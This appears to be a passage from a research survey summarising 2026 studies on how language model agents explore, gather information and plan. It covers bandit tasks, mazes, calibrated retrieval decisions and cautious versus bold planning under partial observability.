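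Making a language model's output more random does not correct its tendency to explore too little. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two tasks, one in which both options paid off 25% of the time and one in which they paid off 75% and 25% of the time. The models explored too little in both. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, changed how their behaviour looked more than it changed their underlying strategy. Exploring too little reduced earnings only in the second task, because both options in the first were equally good.

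In mazes, agents also waste moves on places they already know. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends when it could see only part of a maze. In its written reasoning, it focused on its current position and neglected its past moves. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in small grid worlds often represented the state and the value of actions more reliably than their behaviour suggested. More observation would not help an agent that fails in this way.

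How much information a model should gather depends on how much reward it loses by gathering it. In one task in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a model can answer a factual question at once or first retrieve a document, which multiplies its reward by γ. It should retrieve if γ times its chance of being right afterwards exceeds its chance of being right now. If γ is 0.8 and the chance after retrieval is 75%, it should answer at once only if it is more than 60% sure. This rule requires an accurate estimate of confidence, but a model's stated confidence was off by 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to earlier questions reduced the error to 3 points.

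Ding and colleagues found that agents with ordinary prompts, and even agents trained by reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, did not properly adjust how they gathered information to the uncertainty and the reward lost by gathering it. Giving them explicit probabilities improved their choices, and adding training improved them further. The agents were still maximising mean reward, but now had the usable belief they had lacked.

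Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared cautious agents, which plan only as far as they have observed, with bold agents, which assume the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. They tested three newer models on two tasks, finding a coin among nine rooms and moving household objects. Both kinds of agent solved similar shares of the problems. In the coin task, far fewer of the cautious agents' plans failed, but those agents called the model more often. The bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious ones when given accurate statistics about how the rooms connect, but saved few calls without them.

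The results are averages per problem, so they show the average disadvantage of caution but not its effect on the spread of results. The comparison also favours the bold agents, because the cautious ones never received the statistics. Some of the bold agents treated a connection that held 83% of the time as almost certain. Huang and colleagues tested only accurate statistics, so they did not measure how much this habit would hurt performance if the statistics were wrong. They also tried agents that begin boldly and become cautious after a set number of failures. When the model wrote its own plans, this approach reduced failures while keeping the number of calls close to that of the bold agents.
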